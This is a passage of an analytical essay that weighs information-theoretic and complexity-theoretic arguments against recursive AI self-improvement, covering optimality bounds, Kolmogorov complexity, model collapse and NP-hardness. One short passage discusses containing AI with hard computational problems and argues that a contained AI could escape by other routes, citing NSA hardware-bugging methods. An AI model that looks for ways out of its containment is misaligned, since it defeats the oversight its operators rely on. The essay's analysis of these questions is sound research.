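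This is fairly good evidence that one kind of learner can do well on many real problems, and it counts against the view that every domain needs its own method. It is not evidence that present networks are close to the best possible learner, because a network can favour simple sequences and still need far more examples than necessary.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that choosing among many models by cross-validation causes little overfitting. A self-improving system makes a similar choice when it keeps whichever version tests best. This policy has no guarantee when every world is equally likely, but it has one if the test problems are a random sample of the problems the system will meet later. With k versions and n test problems, the chosen version's true error rate exceeds its test error by at most √((ln k + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 test problems and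 99% confidence, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for a thousand versions and 3.0 for a million. The formula assumes that the designers settled on all the versions before seeing any scores, and it understates the risk if they use each round of scores to design the next version and then reuse the same test.

### The best learner for a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. If a predictor gives heads a probability q, its average score per flip is 0.73·log₂(1/q) + 0.27·log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits, which is smallest at q = 0.73, where it equals 0.8415 bits. Over 1,000 flips, a predictor that always uses q = 0.73 averages 841.5 bits, and no predictor that uses only the earlier flips can average less. Laplace's rule averages 845.6 bits, and always using q = 0.5 gives exactly 1,000.

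| Flips | Knows the bias | Laplace's rule | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 841.5 | 845.6 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,414.6 | 8,420.4 | 10,000 |

A program that starts with blind guessing and can rewrite its own prediction rule gains about 154 bits over 1,000 flips if it finds Laplace's rule. All later rewrites combined, whoever designs them, can gain at most another 4 bits. This remaining gap grows by only about 1.7 bits for each tenfold increase in flips, so the gap per flip shrinks towards zero. If the task is to guess each flip, the best predictor always guesses heads and is right 73% of the time, and a predictor using Laplace's rule will make the same guesses after a few dozen flips.

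The same reasoning works for any fixed distribution of problems. The best learner takes that distribution as its prior and updates it by the rules of probability, and no other learner has a lower average score in bits. Laplace's rule is the best learner if coins of every bias are equally common. The 4 bits come from having to find out which coin it is.

But little remains to gain only because this coin has so little structure to learn. On a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and scores about 924 bits over 1,000 flips, while a predictor that notices the repetition needs perhaps 20. On 1,000 binary digits of π, Laplace's rule does about as badly as blind guessing, and any predictor that recognised the digits would save nearly all of the 1,000 bits. Someone who knew only Laplace's rule could not tell from its scores that so much improvement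 was possible.

### Chollet's claim of an optimum

In March 2026 Chollet made a claim about the limits of intelligence that fits this mathematics much better than his earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorem. In posts quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since once the ball is round enough any improvement is marginal. He grants that smart people are not quite at the optimum and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these advantages too, through external tools.

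The blogger Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, interprets the ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into general models, with Solomonoff's predictor as the theoretical optimum. On this reading, Chollet is right that an optimum exists, as the coin shows. The optimum limits how much a system can learn per unit of data, but it doesn't cap ability, which also depends on how much data the system gets, how fast it works and how many copies of it are running.

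Go shows that a learner can be very capable without being efficient. Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game from scratch in three days and reached a level far above any human. It played vastly more games in that time than a person plays in a lifetime, so it probably learned much less efficiently than a human professional, yet it would beat all of them. Copying also raises ability without any gain in efficiency. Noahpinion points out that the birth rate fixes the number of human minds, while companies can run more AI systems whenever they build more data centres. If a thousand copies each learned no better than a good researcher, together they could still run and interpret far more experiments than one researcher could.

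Towell's main objection is that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook, he writes, stores more items without letting anyone consider more of them together, so people cannot see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of variables at once. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape. That shape depends on how thousands of the protein's parts interact.

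This is too strong as a claim about what people can work out. A processor also combines only a few numbers at a time, and AlphaFold runs on processors, so enough small steps are sufficient. People lack the speed to carry out that many steps. Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold and use it, so it counts as one of their external tools. But then AI counts as well, and the claim that people with tools are near the optimum does not limit how much better the tools can get.

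Towell also objects that an optimum belongs to a particular distribution of problems, and that human minds evolved for a narrow one. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't guarantee, as he claims, that they do badly elsewhere, because a learner can be good across many kinds of problem, as Laplace's rule is across all coins. He is right, though, that being close to the optimum on one distribution is no evidence of being close on another. A predictor that always assumes 73% heads is perfect for the coin above. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, it scores 1,789 bits over 1,000 flips, far worse than blind guessing, while Laplace's rule scores 371 and the best possible predictor 366.

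How far present systems are from the optimum is an open question, and Chollet's quoted posts don't measure it. Towell offers some evidence for Chollet's view by comparing people, who score about 85% on ARC, with AI systems, which scored much lower. ARC is a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test reasoning from a few examples. That comparison is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), verified a score of 97.5% for that Anthropic model on the first version of the test. But a high score is weak evidence about efficiency, because such models train on huge amounts of data before they see a puzzle.

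Noahpinion suggested a year before Chollet that people may already be near the maximum in a few areas. Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, sounds superhuman when he discusses mathematics but ordinary when he discusses where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody can be much better at choosing lunch. But AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments, and Noahpinion also reports that machines are improving quickly in the first two.

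Even near the optimum, a small improvement can matter a lot. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy* observes that people recognise everyday objects with over 99.9% accuracy, and that a drop to 99% would make long tasks difficult. If a task has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time almost never finishes. At 99.9% the worker finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time. Real workers catch some of their mistakes, so the differences would be smaller in practice. But a system that makes a tenth as many errors can take on much longer projects, even if its accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point.

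Chollet's view is strongest where the data contain nothing more to learn. Noahpinion quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many real tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. An election may well resemble the 73% coin, but only measurement can settle whether forecasters are at the 841-bit minimum or still at 950 bits.

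Forecasts of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow rapidly, have a similar limit even with plenty of data. If an error in measuring the present doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about twenty days. A better forecaster could make fuller use of its measurements, but once it had extracted everything in them, it could forecast further ahead only with better instruments.

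## What a system can gain without new data

Some critics think that every closed system, one that receives no new data from outside while trying to improve, is unable to get better, like a forecaster without better instruments. Their argument rests on correct theorems about information, but it also assumes that a system must gain information to gain ability, which is much more doubtful.

### A million generations in thirty bits

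Yampolskiy sets out the definitions behind Matt Mahoney's proof that a self-improving program's Kolmogorov complexity can hardly grow. A goal is a function that scores every possible output. Roughly, one program improves on another if its outputs eventually score higher for the same running time. A program is recursively self-improving if it writes a program that improves on it, which writes a better one, and so on forever.

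As noted earlier, anyone who has the first program, P₁, and the number n can recover the nth version. If P₁ takes no input and does the same thing every time it runs, the full bound is

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of a fixed set of instructions for running each version to get the next. The third term pays for showing the machine where the number n ends. For a million generations it adds 8.6 bits to the 20 or so for writing n, and the total, leaving out c, is still less than four letters of plain text.

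The bound has two exceptions. A program that tosses coins can gain one bit per toss, though the tosses carry no information about anything else. A program that reads a file can gain up to as many bits as the file contains.

But the same bound applies to a chess program that thinks about its move for n seconds. Its choice after an hour is hardly more complex than its choice after a second, because the same code produces both, given n, yet the longer search usually finds a better move. In a 2008 mailing-list message, which Denis (2008) quotes and answers in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney conceded that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary one that would do better if it ran for longer. He suggested reserving the term recursive self-improvement for systems that use only the information they started with. This would include books on how to write books and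 the use of computers to design faster computers, but not machine learning, education or evolution. It would also exclude most of the AI systems that people now worry about.

### Computing adds no information about the world

The *data processing inequality* gives a similar limit on what a system can find out. Let M be some fact about the world, X the data that a system has about it, and Y anything that the system computes from X. Then

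I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a system can see a fair coin toss only through a camera that reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report provides 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of the one bit needed to know the result for certain. The system can sharpen the picture, train a network on it or write a thousand analyses of it, but it will still have at most 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A second, independent look through the same camera raises the total to 0.74 bits.

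Mutual information, however, does not measure how much computation a task takes. The number 1,591 is the product of two primes and determines them, so working out that they are 37 and 43 adds no information in this sense. For a product of 600 digits, nobody knows how to find the primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Scientists have also made large gains from existing data. In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, which he worked out from positions Tycho Brahe had measured before his death in 1601. Kepler had almost no information about Mars beyond Brahe's records, but he could predict its movements far better than Brahe had.

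The inequality limits what a closed system can learn about the world, and the limit depends on the data the system starts with. Someone with a hundred measurements may reach that limit in an afternoon. Language models start with much of the text that people have put online, and nobody knows how many new conclusions could be drawn from it.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, found that strong systems do have to be complex in one respect. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each next symbol. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

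For every predictor there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. For example, if the predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last symbol it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also proved that such predictors exist and need a complexity only slightly above n. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant is enough. But his construction runs every program of up to 1,000 bits in parallel, more than 10³⁰⁰ in total.

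Together with the log n bound, the theorem gives the critics their best argument. A closed, deterministic system that starts with a complexity of a million bits can never produce a successor that learns every sequence of complexity up to two million bits, however it rewrites itself. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney uses the same paper by Legg to ask how complex the first program has to be. Mahoney guesses that the minimum might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language plus that of some model of the environment, which nobody knows.

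Another of Legg's results shows that the ceiling hardly matters in practice. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are, in his words, "practically impossible to compute". A single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program writes the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the next symbol from the first program whose output matches. It can eventually learn any sequence that a realistic process could generate. After 100 symbols, though, it needs more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess, which is far too many to run.

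Computing time is therefore the limit that matters. Legg points out that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time, because reversing a predictor's guess takes almost no computation. Every predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more computation per symbol to generate than the predictor uses. A system can push this limit back with faster hardware or by using its hardware more efficiently, even if its Kolmogorov complexity stays the same.

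Legg's last theorem shows that, when n is large enough, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. Suppose there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000. A small program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor that the proof was about. The search program would need little more than a description of the formal system and the number n, perhaps a thousand bits. But the predictor would have a complexity of about a million bits, and a program that short could not print it. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at an n of around 1,000. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Machine learning has developed that way, though mostly for other reasons.

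### Complexity is not ability

In his list of obstacles, Yampolskiy compares recursive self-improvement to perpetual motion. He reasons that if intelligence is a resource, a system that produces more of it from nothing would violate something like the conservation of energy. The theorems above show that a closed system cannot produce information from nothing, but there is no known conservation law for ability.

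The LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* argues that a program that reasons badly can be more complex than one that reasons well, because a full description of it has to include its particular mistakes. The post responds to a Twitter user, Anton, who had argued from Kolmogorov complexity that recursive self-improvement is impossible. One commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them, and the other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The parabola program is both simpler and more accurate. Other commenters think Anton was assuming that the starting program is already the simplest one that performs as well as it does. In that case a better program might have to be more complex, but the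 first self-improving AI that people write is very unlikely to meet that condition.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero has the same source code after one game as after 10²⁰ games, except for the few characters that set the number of games. The two versions therefore have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, but only the second plays Go well.

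This is possible because the rules of Go, which fit on a page, determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by examining every possible continuation, so perfect play has very low complexity. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and no computer will ever examine them all. Self-play takes far less computation, and although it doesn't reach perfect play, it was enough to beat the best human players.

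*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts a distinction John von Neumann made in the 1940s. He thought that machines below a certain size could build only machines less complicated than themselves, and that larger ones could build machines as complicated or more so. By complication he meant "the potentiality to do things", and explicitly not how involved the machine itself was. His claim is therefore compatible with the log n bound.

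Byrnes accepts part of Anton's argument. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, no system can find it out by building a cleverer successor. But he says that people who expect recursive self-improvement do not claim otherwise. They expect a system to draw new conclusions from what it already knows, run faster, run more copies of itself and carry out more plans at once. He also mentions the roughly 100,000 years of video on YouTube that no AI had watched when he wrote. Watching it would bring in new data, so only a system that isn't closed could gain from it.

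### Training on one's own output

A closed system can also get worse. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a series of models in which each trains partly on the output of the one before. If P is the distribution of real data and Qₜ is the distribution that model t produces, the next model trains on samples from

αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where αₜ is the share of outside information. Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of its training data. The usual training objective for language models does the same.

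If α is zero and training is perfect, each model is an exact copy of the last. Real training uses a finite sample, so the copies have errors. Zenil derives two kinds of damage as αₜ goes to zero. Variety shrinks, because samples miss rare outputs. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that the phrase is missing from the sample, and a model that fits that sample exactly will never produce it. The average output also drifts, because each generation adds a random error and there are no real data to correct it.

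Zenil extends the result to groups of models that learn from each other's output. The group as a whole is then the closed system, and its members converge on a consensus that may not match reality. A member could still gain from the others at first if they had trained on different data from its own.

The damage depends on what happens to the old data. The table gives the expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's error, for a very simple model that estimates the average of some quantity from a sample of fixed size. The quantity's spread is known and does not change.

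| Generation | Only the previous model's output | All data so far, with new generated data each time | All data so far, with new real data each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

In the middle column, the share of real data falls towards zero, as Zenil's theorem requires, but the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total, so its error matters less. A vanishing share of real data is therefore not enough to cause collapse. The system must also discard its old data or let new output outweigh it. Zenil's model keeps the sample size fixed and draws generated data only from the latest model, which amounts to discarding the old data. The middle column also never falls below 1, so generated data never reduce the error below its starting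 value, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

Experiments on model collapse seem to disagree partly because "collapse" can mean that the error grows without limit, as in the table's second column, or only that it stops falling, as in the third. A remedy for one may not work for the other. In the best-known early study, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of earlier ones for several generations, and the models lost the rare parts of the original data first. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Zenil cites results showing that models remain stable if developers keep adding enough real data.

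### What a check adds

Zenil applies his theorem to the intelligence explosion by arguing that a system must rely less on outside information as its self-improvement becomes more autonomous. This does not follow, because his own definition of outside information includes feedback from the environment, simulation results and outputs approved by an external checker. A system that writes programs, runs them and keeps the ones that work gets such information all the time, even if no person is involved.

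A model can use computing time to improve its ability if its answers can be checked. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem of some kind on any attempt. It tries each problem ten times, and an automatic test discards the wrong answers. The model then has at least one correct answer for about 89% of the problems, and training on these answers can teach it to solve more problems on the first attempt. Without the test, 80% of its training answers would be wrong, and training on them would leave its success rate at 20%.

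Zenil says that self-play works for AlphaZero because a game engine gives a perfect verdict, and that no such checker exists for language, general reasoning or the physical world. A learned judge can drift in the same way as the model it judges, and a model can exploit the flaws in a simple fixed test. This is a better argument than the collapse theorem, and the available evidence supports it. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Researchers have demonstrated greater improvement where the check is more reliable. Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions made the translations more fluent but did much less to improve their faithfulness to the original.

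Zenil's remedy is to add a search for short programs that could have generated the data, and to test cause and effect. Searching for programs may help a system find what is already in its data, as Kepler did. But the search is a computation on the same data, so the data processing inequality applies to it as it does to a neural network. A later revision of the paper has a more defensible criterion, which is whether a proposed law or design survives a test whose outcome the model's current beliefs do not determine.

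Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives three conditions for improvement in a closed system: feedback, coverage and scale. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, the winner of each game provides the feedback. The games also have to cover the positions that matter, because a program that plays only one opening will not learn to answer the others. Scale requires a large enough network and enough games. More computing power helps with scale and to some extent with coverage. Feedback is harder to provide, because someone has to find a test that measures the improvement they want.

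### Few real systems are closed

Self-play at board games is a closed system, and so is a program that searches for proofs from fixed axioms and verifies them with a proof checker. Some language models now write their own problems and learn by solving them. Researchers call this "zero-data" training, but the models have already learned from human text.

Most other self-improving systems are open in at least one way. People audit the results in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey. Human review is separate from access to new data, since a system with no human reviewers could still run experiments in the world. Zhang and colleagues add that even agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria.

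An AI company constantly receives new data from its users and the web, so the theorems about closed systems do not apply to it as a whole. But part of its research is more like Go. When researchers train two small models to compare two learning methods, the code, the data and the random seeds determine the result, so the experiment produces almost no new information in Kolmogorov's sense. Yet nobody knows which method will work better until someone runs the experiment, and the researchers need that answer to build a better model.

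A system that only designed, ran and compared such experiments could probably keep improving its learning methods for a long time without new data. But it would have to score them on data it already had, and the scores would become less reliable as it reused the same test questions. It would also need outside data to learn things its records do not settle, such as whether a new drug is safe.

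## Hard computational problems and the returns to more computing power

A system that runs its own experiments can keep learning without new data, but only as fast as it can compute. For some problems, even a thousandfold increase in computing power hardly helps, and critics argue that a self-improving AI would have to solve such problems. Their argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take.

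### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a hiker can carry ten kilograms and has a list of items, each with a weight and a value. Can the hiker carry a selection worth at least $500? Checking a proposed selection only requires adding up its weights and values, but finding one that works may take much longer. A list of n items has 2ⁿ possible selections, which is 1,024 for ten items and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

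Complexity theorists call a program fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast program can solve. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a fast program can check. The hiker's question is in NP because a suitable selection is such a proof. Everything in P is also in NP, and the conjecture P ≠ NP is that some problems in NP are not in P.

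A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast program for it would give a fast program for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP, as the hiker's question is. Another NP-complete problem is *satisfiability*, which is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

A *lower bound* is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of work. Lower bounds are hard to prove because they have to cover programs that nobody has thought of yet. The best lower bound proved for any problem in NP, measured in logic gates, is only a small multiple of n, the input length. NP-hardness is evidence that a problem is hard, not a lower bound, because a fast program for it would also solve thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*,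 a forum post about self-improving AI, accepts that no AI could beat a true lower bound but points out that we know few of them.

Most of these results concern the *worst case*, the amount of computation needed on the hardest inputs. The *average case* can be very different. Quicksort, a common sorting method, makes about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items in random order. In its simplest form, it makes about 500 billion if the items are already in order. Programmers use it anyway, with a small change that makes the bad case very unlikely.

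### What a thousand times more computing buys

The table shows the largest n that a computer can handle with 10¹⁸ steps, and with a thousand times as many.

| Steps for size n | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 69 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 157 | 184 |
| 1.01ⁿ | 4,165 | 4,859 |
| n³ | 1 million | 10 million |
| n² | 1 billion | 32 billion |

If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, a thousand times more computing power adds only about 10 to the largest solvable n, however large it already is. A better algorithm helps much more. Reducing the number of steps from 2ⁿ to 1.3ⁿ multiplies the largest solvable n by about 2.6, whatever the available computing power. Raising n from 59 to 157 with the old algorithm would take about 3 × 10²⁹ times as much hardware. An improvement to 1.3ⁿ is realistic because the best known algorithms for satisfiability take about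 1.31ⁿ steps in the worst case when each clause of the formula has three variables.

### The argument that self-improvement must stall

Laying out a chip's circuits with as little wiring as possible is NP-hard. So is finding the weights that best fit a neural network to its training data, and computer scientists proved in the late 1980s that this is true even for a network of three neurons. If P ≠ NP, no AI can have a fast program that always finds the best layout or the best weights. Critics conclude that each improvement would take the AI far more computation than the last, until progress stalled.

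Keith Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness is a precise notion that covers every program, however clever. He expects hard problems to limit a superhuman AI just as they limit people, though he grants that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. He also suggests that engineers who want to contain AI should build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

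However, cryptographers use random instances of problems that seem hard on average, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist. Attackers can also avoid solving the problems, so hard problems can contain an AI only if it has no other way out. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists US National Security Agency methods revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them.

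The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes at length, tried to quantify the slowdown. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to give the AI too little time. If the team has intelligence 1 and does one unit of work per unit of time, the AI has intelligence 2 and does two. In one unit of time, the AI could design a mind of intelligence √2, or 71% of its own. But the team needed four units of time to build the AI, and in that time the AI would do eight units of work, enough for a mind of intelligence 2.83.

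If every generation gets that much time, the sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4 without reaching it. Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, charted the growth for several levels of difficulty, and Naam concludes from the charts that almost any non-linear difficulty leads to this kind of convergence. The sequence converges because each generation designs its successor from scratch. Gwern objects that an AI could match itself with almost no effort by making a copy.

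The result changes if each generation instead builds on the work of the last. Suppose that reaching ability A takes A^p units of work in total, and that a system of ability A does c·A units a year. Then

dA/dt = (c/p)·A^(2−p)

so the returns parameter r is 2 − p. Naam's N² problem has p = 2 and r = 0, which means that ability rises by the same amount every year without limit. If the amount of hardware also grows in proportion to ability, then r is 3 − p, and the same N² problem gives exponential growth. If the work instead rises exponentially, as e^A, then dA/dt = c·A·e^(−A). Progress is about 800 times slower at A = 10 than at A = 1, but it never quite stops.

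This kind of hardness therefore limits how fast AI can improve, but the limit is strict only if the work required rises very steeply. Nobody has derived p for AI research from the NP-hardness of circuit layout or any other problem.

### Exact answers to the worst inputs

Gwern reconstructs the argument that AI will have little effect because important problems are computationally hard, and thinks it is valid but that each of its premises is questionable or false. According to the argument, most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gains only slightly more, and slight gains have slight consequences in the long run.

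The premise about hard tasks fails because NP-hardness concerns programs that are exactly right on every input. People have found a tour of 85,900 cities and proved that it is the shortest. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A planning program that Gwern cites solved a satisfiability problem with 1.46 million variables, although the number of possible settings has about 440,000 digits.

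Problems like these have structure that a good program can use. Without that structure, even much smaller problems can be too hard to solve in practice. For example, exact solvers can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables when there are about 4.3 three-variable clauses per variable. So whether hardness matters in practice depends on which instances an AI researcher meets, and that can't be inferred from NP-hardness.

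Good approximations are not always available either. In some formulas, each clause has three different variables and is true if at least one of them has the right value. Setting the variables by coin tosses satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, since a clause fails only if all three tosses go the wrong way. If P ≠ NP, no fast program can guarantee a larger share on every such formula, even when some setting satisfies every clause. The unique games conjecture, which is unproved, would imply that simple approximate methods already give the best possible guarantee for many other problems too. But these results are about the worst inputs, and the planning program above satisfied every clause of its formula.

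When finding an exact solution is infeasible, it may be possible to change the problem. A warehouse robot does not need to see as well as a person if its owner paints lines on the floor. Similarly, an AI developer can choose a network that is easier to train instead of finding the best weights for a given one.

Hardness also applies to human designers, who have improved chips and neural networks enormously without finding the best layout or the best weights. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their "imperfect heuristics" were better than ours. Nathan Myhrvold, another critic Gwern quotes, expects people to keep doing provably hard mathematics, which he contrasts with chess and Go, where machines are already superhuman. But Go on a board of arbitrary size is itself at least as hard as any problem in NP.

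### Constant factors and close contests

Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so a program that takes 2ⁿ steps counts the same as one that takes 1,000 times as many. Gwern points out that careful code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, which may allow one agent to handle inputs several times larger than another can. This holds when the running time is polynomial, but not when it is steeply exponential. In the table, a thousandfold speedup makes the largest manageable input ten times larger if the program takes n³ steps, but raises it only from 59 to 69 if the program takes 2ⁿ steps. Gwern also suggests that a powerful agent can always get more hardware, but that too adds little to the input size when the running time is steeply exponential.

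He also argues that a slight advantage can have large consequences. A shipping company that removed the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes would gain a lot, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. By the standard formula, Komodo would score 94% against Carlsen, and it would win 99.8% of five-game matches if there were no draws.

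But a gap of 476 rating points is a large advantage, with the stronger player scoring about fifteen points for every one the opponent scores. A small advantage is decisive only over many rounds, when luck evens out. A player who wins 55% of games wins a five-game match only 59% of the time and a 101-game match 84% of the time, and needs a match of about a thousand games to be almost certain of winning.

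A bigger problem with using contests as evidence about self-improvement is that a contest rewards being ahead of a rival, while self-improvement depends on the absolute size of each gain. An AI that designs networks 1% better than people do might take over the whole market for network design, but its next network would still be only 1% better. Gwern's examples are good evidence that a modest lead over people could matter a great deal, but not that the lead would grow.

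Gwern gives a better example by comparing brains. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, and he thinks each added neuron probably contributed less intelligence than the one before. This is a guess, because nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence across species. But if he is right, humans' takeover of the planet shows that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous effects.

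### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

The most ambitious complexity-theory argument against AI concerns learning from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that nobody can build an AI with human-like cognition in a feasible amount of time. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

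They imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free samples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program of at most K bits that picks a behaviour people might show in a given situation. The program can be wrong most of the time, as long as it beats chance by at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of the situation's description and d is fixed. This margin can shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. The learning method also needs to succeed only some of the time.

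The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The samples are strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, assuming a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP that also covers programs that make random choices.

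If the engineer had a fast learning method, one could run it several times on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test each program it produces on new samples. If a good predictor exists, at least one run will very probably produce a program that does clearly better than chance, and if no good predictor exists, no run can. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so no such method exists.

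The proof is sound for a learner that must handle every distribution of data that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the engineer needs to handle only one, the distribution of human behaviour. The claim concerns data from people, but the proof allows data from anywhere. The same proof would therefore show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, even though a fast program can solve any formula whose clauses each have only two variables.

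Guerzhoy thinks a repair would be difficult. It would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, and it would have to account for real learners' inductive biases, which suit some kinds of data. Finding a part of human behaviour that no program can feasibly learn would not necessarily be enough. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the key, but failing to predict it would hardly make an AI unlike a human. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible, only that no one has proved the opposite.

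His objection seems decisive. Chollet made a similar mistake when he reasoned from all possible problems to the ones people face. The theorem also sets a very low bar, which present systems seem to clear. Language models reply sensibly to most questions people ask them, and a random string of characters almost never would. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that these systems look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. Such tests do find errors, but a system can make many errors and still do far better than chance.

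Even a repaired proof would not rule out recursive self-improvement. An AI can be good at improving AI without resembling a person, and it can learn from experiments as well as from examples of human behaviour.

### Limits on the methods now in use

Some lower bounds apply to parts of current AI systems. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use an operation called attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network scores how well it matches every other token, then averages information from all of them, weighted by those scores. The work grows with the number of pairs, which is a million for a text of 1,000 tokens and a trillion for a text of a million tokens.

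*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that no algorithm can do this substantially faster on all inputs if the *strong exponential time hypothesis* is true. This conjecture states that when clauses can be any length, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for any fixed ε above zero, so nothing is much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. The conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP. It is compatible with the 1.31ⁿ algorithms because their advantage shrinks as clauses get longer.

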